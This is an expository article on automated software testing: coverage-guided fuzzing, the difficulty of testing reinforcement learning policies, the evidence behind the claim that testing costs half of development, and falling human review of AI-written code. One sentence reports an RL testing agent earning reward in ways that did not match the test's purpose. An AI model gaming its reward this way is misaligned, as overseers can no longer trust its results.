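# The cost of software testing, and why reinforcement learning systems lack systematic tests

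## How automated testing works, and what a reinforcement learning system is

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what its makers intended. Tests can reveal errors, but they can almost never prove that a program is correct, because even a small program accepts more inputs than anyone could try. An often-repeated estimate puts testing at about half the cost of developing software. This expense is one reason programmers have built tools that generate and run tests automatically.

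Reinforcement learning produces a program without anyone writing its decision rules. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes an agent that has to learn how to behave by trial and error in a changing environment. The environment returns a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, control robots and drive simulated cars. The trained agent is a program that takes in an observation and returns an action. It has to be tested, but the tools for doing that systematically are much less developed than the tools for ordinary code.

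### A fuzzer on a tiny program

The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a function of a few lines called `crashme`. It takes a string and works like this:

```
if character 1 is "b":
    if character 2 is "a":
        if character 3 is "d":
            if character 4 is "!":
                crash
```

Anyone who reads the code can see the problem immediately, but a tool that tries random strings has almost no chance of finding it, because four bytes can take 2^32 values (about 4.3 billion) and only one of them spells "bad!".

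A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on many automatically altered inputs. The coverage-guided kind also watches which parts of the code each input reaches, and repeats a short loop:

1. Pick an input from a pool. At the start the pool holds a single seed, here the string "good".
2. Mutate it: insert a random character, delete one, or flip one bit of one.
3. Run the program on the result and record which lines or branches it executed.
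4. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, add the new input to the pool. If not, throw it away.
5. If the program crashed, save the input and report it. Then go back to the start.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), released in 2013, made this design popular. It inserts a small counter after every conditional jump in the program to keep a rough tally of the branches each input takes. In the last step, its successor, AFL++, stores any input that causes a new crash or hang, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison chapter on the tool.

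*Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of notes for the university course SWEN90006, works through the arithmetic of this loop for a program similar to `crashme`. Suppose each mutation picks one of the four bytes and replaces it with a random byte. The chance of turning "good" into "bood" is then 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1024, and the fuzzer will probably have done it after about 700 attempts. Because "bood" takes a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the pool, and finding the next letter takes a search of about the same size. Instead of one search with odds of 1 in 4.3 billion, the fuzzer does four with odds of roughly 1 in 1000 each, so a few thousand mutations are enough.

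The Fuzzing Book ran a blind fuzzer, with no coverage feedback, on `crashme` for 30,000 inputs. Its best input was "bo", which has one correct letter. With feedback, another 30,000 inputs left a pool of "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u". The last has three correct letters, but the run never reached the crash. A later guided run of 10,000 inputs did, and 62 of its inputs began with "bad!". Both guided runs used the same feedback method and differed only in luck, so a single run is weak evidence of a fuzzer's quality. The book warns readers who repeat its experiments that the supposedly better fuzzer sometimes fails to outperform the other.

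### Test cases, oracles and adequacy

Every automated testing method needs three things, and `crashme` has all of them. A *test case* is one situation in which the tester runs the system and judges it; in `crashme`, it is a string. An *oracle* is the means of judging whether the outcome is right or wrong; in `crashme`, it is the crash. An *adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding when a set of test cases is thorough enough, for example "every line has run at least once".

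A *fault* is a defect in the system, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that someone sees when the system runs. In `crashme`, the fault is the innermost line, which is always present but causes a failure only for strings that begin with "bad!".

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, frame automated testing as an optimisation problem. The problem includes a system, a domain of possible inputs, an oracle that maps an input and the resulting behaviour to pass or fail, and constraints such as a computing budget. The tester looks for the subset of inputs that maximises a utility function within these constraints, usually coverage or the number of faults detected.

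In the guided run that found no crash, the adequacy criterion revealed a gap in the testing. The coverage record showed that one line had never executed in thirty thousand inputs, so the tester knew that the absence of failures was no evidence about that line.

This testing was easy for reasons that do not apply to every program. The program ran about 7,000 times a second, and the same string always took the same path through the code. Counting the branches each input reached gave partial credit to partly correct inputs. Nobody had to specify what `crashme` is for to know that it should not crash. By contrast, a sorting function that returns its list in the wrong order does not crash, so somebody must first write down what "sorted" means to catch the error.

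A guided fuzzer depends most on the program's branches. SWEN90006 shows this by rewriting the example to compare all four bytes with "bad!" in a single step. The same input still triggers the same fault, but the program now has only two paths and every wrong string takes the same one, so the guided fuzzer does no better than random guessing.

### The Markov decision process, and a car in a valley

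The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). One such task is MountainCar, a small benchmark in which a car sits in a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it has to swing back and forth to build momentum.

- S is the set of states. In MountainCar a state is two numbers, the car's position and its velocity.
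- A is the set of actions. The standard version of the task has three: push left, push right, or do nothing.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. MountainCar follows fixed mechanics, so one next state has probability 1. In a simulated street with other traffic, the probability can be spread over many.
- R is the reward function. The standard version of MountainCar gives −1 for every step until the car arrives.
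- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A *policy* π is the rule that chooses an action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, and the *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γ^t r_t. With γ = 1, a car that arrives after 120 steps has a return of −120, and one still in the valley when time runs out at step 200 has a return of −200. Training searches for a policy that maximizes expected return.

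*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses MountainCar as one of its test subjects. The policy tested is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected return from each action, with about 134,000 weights. An episode passes if the car's position exceeds 0.5 within 200 steps. Kang and colleagues call any other episode a "crash", but *failure* is the better word because nothing collides and no program stops. The policy fails 1.1% of the time on randomly chosen starts.

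Here a test case is a starting state. Betten and colleagues make that exact by defining it as a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the state in which the episode begins and the key fixes every random draw the simulator will make. Running policy π on x produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, exec(x, π). The oracle applies a testing criterion TC to that trajectory:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), which is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

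Some starting states are hopeless, because no sequence of actions would lead from them to success. A tester learns nothing about a policy from its failure in such a state. This problem doesn't arise with `crashme`, where any string is a fair input.

Kang and colleagues also tested a policy for CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and the table compares both policies with `crashme`. The policies' speeds come from 12-hour runs of random testing, with 626,885 test cases for MountainCar and 2,377 for CARLA. `crashme` ran on different hardware, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

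| | `crashme` | MountainCar policy | CARLA policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | a string | a starting position | 66 numbers setting the route, weather and other vehicles |
| Failure | the program crashes | position 0.5 not passed within 200 steps | a collision, or no arrival within 200 steps |
| Speed | about 7,000 a second | about 15 a second | about one every 18 seconds |
| Branches that tell test cases apart | four | practically none in the network | practically none in the network |

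Much of the slowdown comes from the task itself. One MountainCar test case can take 200 decisions, each requiring a pass through the network, and CARLA also has to simulate a city street.

### The training program, the policy and the deployed system

"Testing a reinforcement learning system" can mean testing any of three objects, and results about one do not transfer to the others.

The training program is ordinary hand-written code. It contains the learning algorithm, the reward function and often the simulator, and it can have ordinary faults such as a wrong sign in an update rule. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of code. It formally specifies temporal difference methods, a well-known family of learning algorithms, and checks implementations against the specification with property-based tests. In these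 tests, a tool generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each.

The training program produces a trained policy, which is the agent under test in most of the research. A flawless training program can still produce a bad policy. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to land a spaceship. If the reward function puts too much weight on landing fast, the agent may hit the ground at high speed even though no line of the learning algorithm is wrong. The word "fault" is harder to define for a policy than for `crashme`, where a programmer can delete the faulty line. A policy's defect is spread over its weights in a way nobody can pinpoint, and the usual repair is to train again.

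A deployed system includes the policy, sensors, motors, other software and any safeguards. In the spaceship example, a policy that lands perfectly in the simulator can still crash if a defective sensor overstates the altitude and the agent fires its engine too late. Deployed systems also keep changing. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) lists rapid configuration changes, opaque models and high-dimensional parameter spaces among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests.

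A separate and larger literature uses reinforcement learning to test other software. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) covers work on compilers, autonomous driving systems and general-purpose programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), for example, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues trained an agent to find conditions that expose flaws in a mobile robot's collision avoidance. The agent was effective, but the conditions it found could lack variety, and it sometimes earned reward in ways that did not match the purpose of the test. In this literature the learned agent tests something else, so its successes are not evidence that anyone can test a learned agent well. The two subjects overlap only when a tester uses one trained agent to look for failures in another.

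### What "unstructured and complex" could mean

The usual explanation for the lack of systematic tests is that learned systems are unstructured and complex. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a 2019 DeepMind post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, similarly argues that the software engineer's toolkit, from unit tests to formal verification, is very hard to carry over to neural networks because of "the scale and lack of structure in these models". The usual explanation is too vague as stated to be right or wrong, but it contains at least four separate claims that can each be checked against a particular system.

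One claim is that nobody has written a specification. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and they add that correct behaviour in AI systems is often difficult to state precisely. Without a specification, the only oracle left is a person who watches the agent and judges its behaviour. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (2024) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, this was still the main method for reinforcement learning programs. The reward function is precise and already written, but it cannot always replace a specification, because the spaceship that lands too fast still scores well on it. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also warns that the agent's reward does not always suffice for detecting functional faults. The claim is false for some systems, such as MountainCar, whose specification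 fits in half a sentence. It is true of a system only if nobody has written down a rule that takes a recorded episode and returns pass or fail.

Another claim is that the code has no structure that corresponds to behaviour. This is largely true of neural network policies. The deep Q-network in MountainCar performs the same multiplications and additions in every state, so a tool that counts executed lines would report full coverage after the first step of the first episode. A coverage-guided fuzzer has the same problem here as with the rewritten program that compares four bytes at once. Every input takes the same path, so coverage does not show whether one input came closer to a failure than another. The episode itself does contain signals of this kind, such as how close the car got to 0.5, and fuzzers built for policies rely on them. It is still unclear whether any such signal can also do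 the branch counter's other job, which is to identify behaviour that no test has touched.

"Trial and error" can refer to two things in reinforcement learning. The agent learns by trial and error, which is what defines reinforcement learning. Developers often work that way too, adjusting rewards and settings until a training run comes out well. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* describes the development of these applications as exploratory and not yet systematic, with the result that specifications are seldom reused and programming errors are more likely. Better engineering habits could fix that, but they will not fix a problem with the agent's own trial and error. Training is random, both in the network's initial weights and in the states the agent happens to visit, so two runs of the same program typically produce policies that behave differently. Betten and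 colleagues point out that developers commonly train several policies, while most test generators produce a suite for a single policy, and nobody knows how useful that suite is for the next one.

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) call the testing of deep reinforcement learning agents notoriously difficult, partly because the state space is immense and neither the agent nor the environment is deterministic. Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either. Four bytes already allow 4.3 billion inputs, but the fuzzer needed only a few thousand steps because the branches divided the search into pieces. A large state space becomes a serious obstacle when nothing guides the search and each test is slow. Kohli and colleagues note that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable where one mistake can have large consequences. If a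 driving policy failed in one random test case out of a million, a tester running cases at the CARLA speed in the table would need about 210 days to expect a single failure.

Chance adds a cost of its own, and Tappler and colleagues give a formula for it. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, a tester must repeat the action

rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

times. For an outcome with probability 0.1 and a confidence of 90%, that is 22 repetitions. For an outcome with probability 0.01 it is 230, and a thorough search pays that price for every action in every state it visits. Fixing the simulator's random key, as Betten and colleagues do, makes a test repeatable again, so a developer can replay a failure. But each key is one draw of luck, and a pass under one key leaves the others untested.

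A lack of tools may also explain part of the gap. Gross and colleagues report that no mature, unified tool support exists for testing policies, mainly because testing methods and tasks have varied requirements and software frameworks differ. In one of their examples, the older OpenAI Gym typically returns a single "done" flag at the end of an episode, while its successor, Gymnasium, distinguishes an episode that terminated from one that was cut short. In MountainCar, an episode terminates when the car reaches the top and is cut short when the car runs out of time. A tester who moves from one framework to the other may therefore have to rewrite even the simplest oracle.

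## How much of development cost goes to testing, and what automation can save

People estimate the savings from test automation using the claim that testing takes about half the cost of software development. If half the budget goes to testing, a tool that removes a quarter of the testing cost saves an eighth of the budget. If the share is only a tenth, the same tool may not pay for itself. The claim is about fifty years old, and its early versions were based on experience rather than records of project spending. Later measurements are mostly lower, but they count different things, so they don't by themselves show that the claim is wrong.

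### Where the half comes from

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gives a rule for scheduling software projects in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that allots half the time to testing. One quarter of the schedule is for testing components and early versions of the system, and another quarter is for testing the whole system with every component in hand. Planning gets one third of the schedule and coding gets one sixth.

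He calls this a "rule of thumb" and writes that he had used it successfully for some years. The rule covers calendar time, not money. He also describes this half of the schedule as time for "debugging of completed code", so it includes finding the causes of failures and presumably repairing them. Few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had planned to spend half their schedule on testing, but most of them ended up doing so. This observation is the nearest thing to data in the chapter, and he doesn't say how many projects he looked at or how he divided up their time. A page later he complains that managers' estimates are "supported by little data, and certified chiefly by the hunches of the managers", a criticism that also applies to his own rule.

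Testing that takes half of a project's schedule can take more or less than half of its budget, depending on how many people are working at the time. Brooks points out that a project is fully staffed when system testing begins, so each day costs the most then. Suppose a ten-month project employs four people for the first five months and eight for the last five. If testing fills the last five months, it takes 40 of the 60 person-months, or two thirds of the labour. If most of the programmers left before system testing began, testing would take much less than half of the labour.

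In the third edition of *The Art of Software Testing*, Myers (2012) says that testing takes about 50% of the elapsed time and more than 50% of the total cost of "a typical programming project". One would expect testing's share of cost to be higher than its share of time if projects add staff towards the end. The figures are a generalisation and don't come from measuring a sample of projects.

*The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), which the research institute RTI prepared for the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar claim, putting the cost of identifying and correcting defects at "over half of development costs". The sentence cites no source, and its figure covers debugging and repair as well as testing. The next sentence cites Beizer (1990) for the estimate that testing takes 30 to 90% of the labour needed to produce a working program, "depending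 on the accounting methods used". That range is too wide to be much help in planning a testing budget.

A table elsewhere in the same report implies a smaller share for testing. It divides development effort by decade, and for the 1990s it gives 40% to requirements analysis, 30% to design and 30% to everything else. If coding and all testing together took 30%, testing alone cannot have taken half. The two passages are consistent only if developers did a lot of defect correction during analysis and design. The table comes from an unpublished 1995 master's thesis from Lund, *Formalizing Use Cases with Message Sequence Charts*, whose title doesn't suggest a study of how projects spend their effort.

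In *Real Money*, a column for software testers about the NIST report, Hayes thought the 1990s numbers were "wishful thinking". She called their source a "1995 book", but it was a student's thesis. She also cited the report's estimate that programmers spend 10% of their time testing and software engineers 35%, and noted that the report does not explain how the two groups differ.

NIST also cites project data from Boehm (1976) to support the claim that defects cost more to repair the later they are found. In those data, a defect costs 0.2 units to repair at the requirements stage, 5 during system testing and 15 during installation testing. These figures are relevant to when to test, but they don't measure testing's share of development cost. It is easy to confuse the two claims because both appear in arguments for spending more on testing.

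The one-half figure appears in teaching material without its qualifications. *Why Teach Software Testing?*, a web page that accompanies a textbook, is meant to persuade university departments to offer a testing course. It states that testing accounts for more than half the cost of developing software and that developers spend 50% of their time testing, but gives no source for either claim. The claims are also separate, because a company with a large testing department could spend half its budget on testing while its developers hardly tested at all.

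### What logged hours and budgets show

Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) checked the claim about developers' time in *Developer Testing in the IDE*. They list Brooks's estimate of one half among the software engineering "folklore" that they wanted to replace with observation. Over two and a half years, 2,443 software engineers used one of two free plugins that recorded their activity in Eclipse, IntelliJ, Android Studio or Visual Studio. These are integrated development environments (IDEs), the editors in which programmers write, run and debug code.

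The plugins recorded when a developer was reading or typing, and whether the open file contained tests or production code (the code that goes into the product). On average, test files accounted for 28% of a project's recorded time in both kinds of file. Many of the developers had also estimated this share when they registered a project, and their average estimate was 49%.

The self-estimates are somewhat suspect. Developers gave them by moving a slider that started at 50%. They had to move it before they could continue, but an average within one point of the starting position is weak evidence of what they believed beforehand. The logged share is more reliable, though it depends on the averaging method. In the 28% average, a weekend experiment counts as much as a product with thousands of logged hours. When Beller and colleagues pooled all the hours, tests took only 11%.

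They preferred the higher figure because a small group of heavy users had contributed most of the sessions, and because the pooled shares differed implausibly between editors, from 1.5% in IntelliJ to 40% in Visual Studio. A second sample, normalised to limit the influence of heavy users, gave 26%. The choice is less obvious for someone drawing up a budget, because a budget adds all projects together and large ones dominate the total.

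Neither figure is a share of project cost. The researchers left out manual testing, tests that run on a build server, and the work of dedicated testers. They also had no record of meetings or design work, and they assumed that developers split their time between tests and production code in the same proportion away from the editor as in it. They say that working out what an organisation spends would require real project accounts. The study therefore cannot refute Myers, who was writing about whole projects, but it is strong evidence against the claim that developers spend half their time testing. More than half of the projects showed no sign of anyone opening a test, even though the sample probably leaned towards people with an interest in testing.

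Figures for the share of money spent on testing are harder to find than figures for the share of time. Computerworld published estimates that ACC, New Zealand's public accident insurer, made of its own spending. For minor changes to existing systems, about 6% of the cost had gone to testing that year. For a major project, ACC would expect at least 10%, not counting the cost of outside testing firms. Including those firms raised its estimate of the average for the same projects to between 15 and 19%.

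Debugging makes an even bigger difference, and nobody has measured it well. *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, a 2021 paper, reviews earlier attempts. In one of them, logs showed that developers spent 14% of their active IDE time in the debugger, while the developers reported spending 20 to 60% of their working time on debugging. The researchers who collected the logs argued that developers overestimate. But time in the debugger leaves out some debugging, because developers also look for faults by editing code and rerunning it. It's often impossible to tell from a keystroke log whether an edit was part of that search or ordinary programming.

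### One project, five shares

A made-up project shows how much testing's share of the cost can change with what counts as testing. The project takes 1,000 person-days, including repairing faults in the first year after release. In each row, the last column gives testing's share if "testing" means that row and every row above it.

| Activity | Person-days | Share so far |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running tests | 150 | 15% |
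| Debugging (finding what caused a failure) | 120 | 27% |
| Fixing faults before release | 80 | 35% |
| Reviewing code | 50 | 40% |
| Maintenance (repairing faults after release) | 100 | 50% |
| Writing new code | 300 | not testing |
| Planning and design | 200 | not testing |

All five shares describe the same project, and a manager could defend any of them. NIST's category, "identifying and correcting defects", covers at least the first three rows. Brooks's half, which he also calls debugging, covers roughly the same rows but is a share of calendar time.

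The total also changes if a company pays for maintenance from a separate budget, as many do. The project then has 900 person-days, and the four remaining rows of checking make up 44% of them. If the developers debug and fix faults entirely in production files, and plan and review outside the editor, a plugin like the one Beller and colleagues used would record 150 days in test files and 500 in production files. It would report 23% for a project in which tests took 15% of the labour.

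Comparing a real budget with the well-known figure of 50% therefore requires knowing which of these rows the budget includes. A team that spends 15% on writing and running tests isn't necessarily testing less than a team that reports 50%, because the 50% may include more of the rows.

### The arithmetic of automation

The saving from automation is a product of three fractions, minus a cost:

net saving = s × a × r − c

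Here s is testing's share of development cost, a is the fraction of testing work that a tool can automate, r is the fraction of effort the tool saves on that work, and c is the cost of building and maintaining the automation, also as a share of development cost.

With a = 40% and r = 60%, the gross saving is 12% of development cost (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6) if testing takes half of that cost, and 4.8% if it takes a fifth. On a project of 1,000 person-days, those savings are 120 and 48 person-days respectively.

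Whether the tool pays for itself then depends on c. Suppose the automation takes 60 days to build and 20 days to maintain for each release, and each release takes 1,000 person-days. If the gross saving is 120 days per release, the team is 40 days ahead after the first release. If it is 48 days, the team is 32 days behind after the first release, 4 behind after the second, and ahead only after the third. A team that bought the tool because of the 50% figure, for a product with one release, would therefore have lost money if it saved only 48 days.

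A subtler mistake is to take s from one definition and a from another. Suppose a correct estimate is that a tool can take on 40% of the work of writing and running tests and remove 60% of the effort there. In the example project, that saves 150 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 36 days. Multiplying the same two percentages by the wide 50% share gives 120 days, more than three times as much. But the wide share is mostly debugging, repair and review, which the estimate didn't cover. To save 120 days on writing and running tests alone, a tool would have to eliminate 80% of that work.

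The formula also omits the cost of diagnosing and fixing the failures that a test generator, such as a fuzzer, finds. If the tool finds 40 additional failures and each takes half a day to diagnose and fix, it adds 20 days of work to the project. Labour costs before release therefore rise even when the tool works as intended. The benefit comes later, as fewer repairs after release and fewer problems for users.

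The NIST report gives some idea of how large that later return might be. According to Hayes, it estimates that inadequate testing costs the US economy $59.5 billion a year, with users bearing 64% and developers 36%. The cost per developer or tester is $69,945, and "feasible" improvements could avoid about half of it. RTI surveyed software developers and users in transportation manufacturing and financial services, then projected the results to the whole country, so the savings are estimated rather than observed. Still, if the split is even roughly right, most of the benefit never appears in a development budget, and the case for better testing doesn't depend on testing taking half of development cost.

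### What automation has achieved

Some of the firmer results concern machine time. Beller and colleagues describe work at Microsoft by Herzig and colleagues, who built a cost model for choosing which tests to skip. In a simulation on Windows and Office, the model would have skipped 40% of test executions. Beller's group found similar potential savings in its own logs from Eclipse and Android Studio, where running the right 60% of test cases would have caught every failure. A tool would have to predict which 60% to run, since that is known only afterwards.

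Skipping a test saves more time on a shared server than in a developer's editor. Most of the tests that developers ran in their editors finished within five seconds, so skipping one saves almost no human time. A build on a shared server takes 20 minutes on average, and skipping tests there helps by shortening the queue. Skipping tests in either place does not reduce the work of writing them or interpreting a failure.

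The same logs contain evidence about upkeep, the part of c that is easiest to forget. On average, 12% of a project's test cases were flaky, meaning they passed on one run and failed on another with no change to the code. The researchers never recorded a successful run for 32% of the failing test cases. Some of those were presumably new tests for unfinished code, but others were probably broken tests that nobody repaired. An automated suite in that condition needs its owners' attention every time it runs.

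Some review work can also be automated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on code changes written by AI, cites a study in which developers at Google used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5% of reviewers' comments. That figure is a measured value of *a* for one narrow activity. Even if all 50 days of review in the example were spent answering comments, and the machine's edits removed all the effort of answering the comments they dealt with, the saving would be under 4 days in 1,000.

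None of these results comes from counting person-days before and after a team automated its testing, so the 40% and 60% in the worked calculation are assumptions. A team using the formula has to estimate both from its own records.

### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools can raise the share of development time spent on checking without anyone doing more of it, because they reduce the work of writing code and the checking still has to be done. In the example project, suppose an AI tool halves the 300 days of writing new code and affects nothing else. The project now takes 850 days, and checking, in the widest sense, still takes 500 of them, so its share rises from 50 to 59%.

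*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens in practice, based on a single mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

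The company got the doubling it wanted in pull requests per active developer, which rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

The company coped mainly by letting software do the reviewing:

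| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing in total but less per change, because the volume of pull requests tripled. Multiplying the rates in the table by the volume shows that the number of pull requests reviewed by a person rose about 2.4-fold, and the number that received a written comment rose about 1.7-fold. He and colleagues counted reviews and delays, not working time, so it is unknown whether people spent more hours reviewing. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment, which may take anywhere from a few seconds to half an hour of reading.

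Repair work may also have grown. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. Maintenance changes, which include tests, grew at the overall rate. If testing is defined to include fixing faults, this is limited evidence of a shift towards testing. The classification of pull requests relies partly on their titles, which AI tools often write, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new AI-written code.

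Quality did not visibly fall under the lighter review. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are short-term measures, and He and colleagues warn that they do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability problems. The firm was also an unusually favourable place for such an experiment, with no limits on AI spending. Its bill for one of the tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Any calculation of cost shares at such a company would have to include that bill, which a share of working hours leaves out.

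Open-source projects show a similar decline in review, though the evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the data is weighted by contributor, most likely because a minority of prolific AI users accounts for it and reviewers don't avoid AI-written code in general. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests produced by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Among those, contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

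AI-written code seems to take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds when they compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, but they did find that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

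AI-written code has clearly increased the amount of checking to do. There is much weaker evidence that people are putting more effort into checking, and in many projects they seem to have let more changes through with little or no review. None of these studies reports checking as a share of development cost, so they don't show whether the old estimate of half is now too high or too low.

### Reinforcement learning projects

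All of these figures come from ordinary software, and there is no good reason to assume that testing also takes half the development cost of a reinforcement learning project.

Reinforcement learning work is hard to divide into programming, debugging and testing. A developer who changes a reward function, retrains the agent and watches a few episodes is doing all three at once. Retraining, the usual repair for a bad policy, takes mostly computing time. A plugin that logs open test files would record almost none of this work, and an estimate based only on salaries would omit the cost of the machines, including those that run the simulated episodes.

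The formula for savings still applies, but such a project differs most in how test results are judged. For `crashme`, a tool can both run the test cases and judge them, but many policies have no automatic oracle. MountainCar has one, so Kang and colleagues' tool could judge all 626,885 episodes of its random-testing run by itself. A person who watched each episode for ten seconds would need about 218 eight-hour days to do the same. Without a written rule for failure, somebody has to watch the episodes, and a faster test generator adds to that work.

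## Deciding what counts as a failure

Every reinforcement learning system already has a reward function, so one easy way to define a failure is as any return below a set minimum.

In Acrobot, an agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height and loses one point per step. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts any episode with a return below −100 as a failure. The tested agent averages −81, and two hours of fuzzing produced about 1,180 failures, more than in any of the paper's other four tasks. But nothing in Acrobot itself sets the limit at 100 steps, and a different cut-off would have given a different number of failures.

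### Why the reward is not a specification

A low return doesn't always mean the agent did badly. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages. Its policy may be bad, or somebody may have put down a pallet that blocks every route, in which case retraining won't help.

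A high return can also hide unsafe behaviour. Mehta and colleagues tested this with a navigation task in which three agents must each reach a landmark without colliding. With the normal reward, the agents failed about 98 of roughly 9,940 solvable tasks. When the researchers removed the penalty for collisions, that rose to about 3,370. A tester who judged these agents by their training reward would miss the collisions, because that reward no longer penalises them.

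A flawed reward doesn't always cause more failures, though. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, a badly weighted reward cut the number of errors from about 263 to 125, because the agent flew faster and got away from the other aircraft. (Another table in the paper gives different totals for this task but shows the same direction.)

For most tasks, nobody knows the best achievable return. CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, is an exception because episodes end after 500 steps and the maximum score is 500. In MountainCar, you can't tell from the return alone whether −130 from some starting position is nearly perfect or 20 steps too slow.

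Sometimes there isn't even a single scale for judging a system. Zhang, Song and colleagues, in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, compare two controllers for an upside-down pendulum. One steadies it in 10 seconds on average but overshoots by up to 15 degrees. The other takes 15 seconds and overshoots by at most 5 degrees. Neither controller is incorrect, and which one is better depends on what the pendulum is for. A reward function has to assign weights to speed and overshoot, and those weights may be only a developer's guess.

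### Hard safety conditions

The simplest oracle is a condition that a program can check at every step. In CartPole, He and colleagues record a failure when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units. In Hopper and Walker2D, which simulate robots with one leg and two legs, they record a failure when the robot falls or a joint exceeds its limits. These checks take very little computation, and anyone can verify a reported failure by replaying the episode.

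Even these simple conditions involve choices. BipedalWalker is another simulated two-legged robot that walks over rough ground. Kang and colleagues count a failure if it falls within 300 steps, while Mehta and colleagues require it to stay upright for 2,000, so a robot that falls at step 900 fails only under the second definition. The first group's agent failed 1.6% of random test cases and the second group's about 79%. The agents and the terrain also differed, so we can't tell from these rates which robot walks better.

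A hard condition catches only the failures its writer specified. A pole that leans at 11.9 degrees for a whole episode passes. So does a robotic arm that finishes its job but wastes energy, or a delivery robot that always picks congested streets. The last two examples come from He and colleagues, who note that inefficiency can become dangerous, since a robot in heavy traffic is more likely to have an accident or run out of battery.

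### Unfair outcomes among several agents

A written condition can also cover failures other than crashes. When several agents learn together, training usually maximises the team return, the sum of their individual rewards. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) points out that a fleet of service robots can complete every request while one robot stands idle. The return is high and nobody gets hurt, but the idle robot is wasted and the others do all the work.

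Their oracle uses Jain's fairness index, a standard measure of how evenly a resource is shared:

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N × Σ xᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the total reward of agent i over the episode and N is the number of agents. With three robots, the index is 1 if each earns 10, 0.67 if two earn 10 and the third earns nothing, and 0.33 if one earns everything. An episode is a fairness failure if the index is at or below a chosen threshold.

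FairTest looks for such episodes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising episodes so far. It favours episodes that have a low index, that a trained classifier predicts to be unfair, or in which the policy was nearly undecided between actions. Wang and Xie ran it on three simulated environments and two learning algorithms, with 18,000 episodes per run. On average, it found 221% more fairness failures than the strongest of four baselines. One baseline was random testing and the other three were designed to find other kinds of failure, which makes the margin less impressive.

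It is harder to say whether a low index should count as a failure. In one environment, three agents collect food, and one has twice the level of the other two, so it can pick up items that neither of the others can pick up alone. It isn't obvious that the agents should get equal shares.

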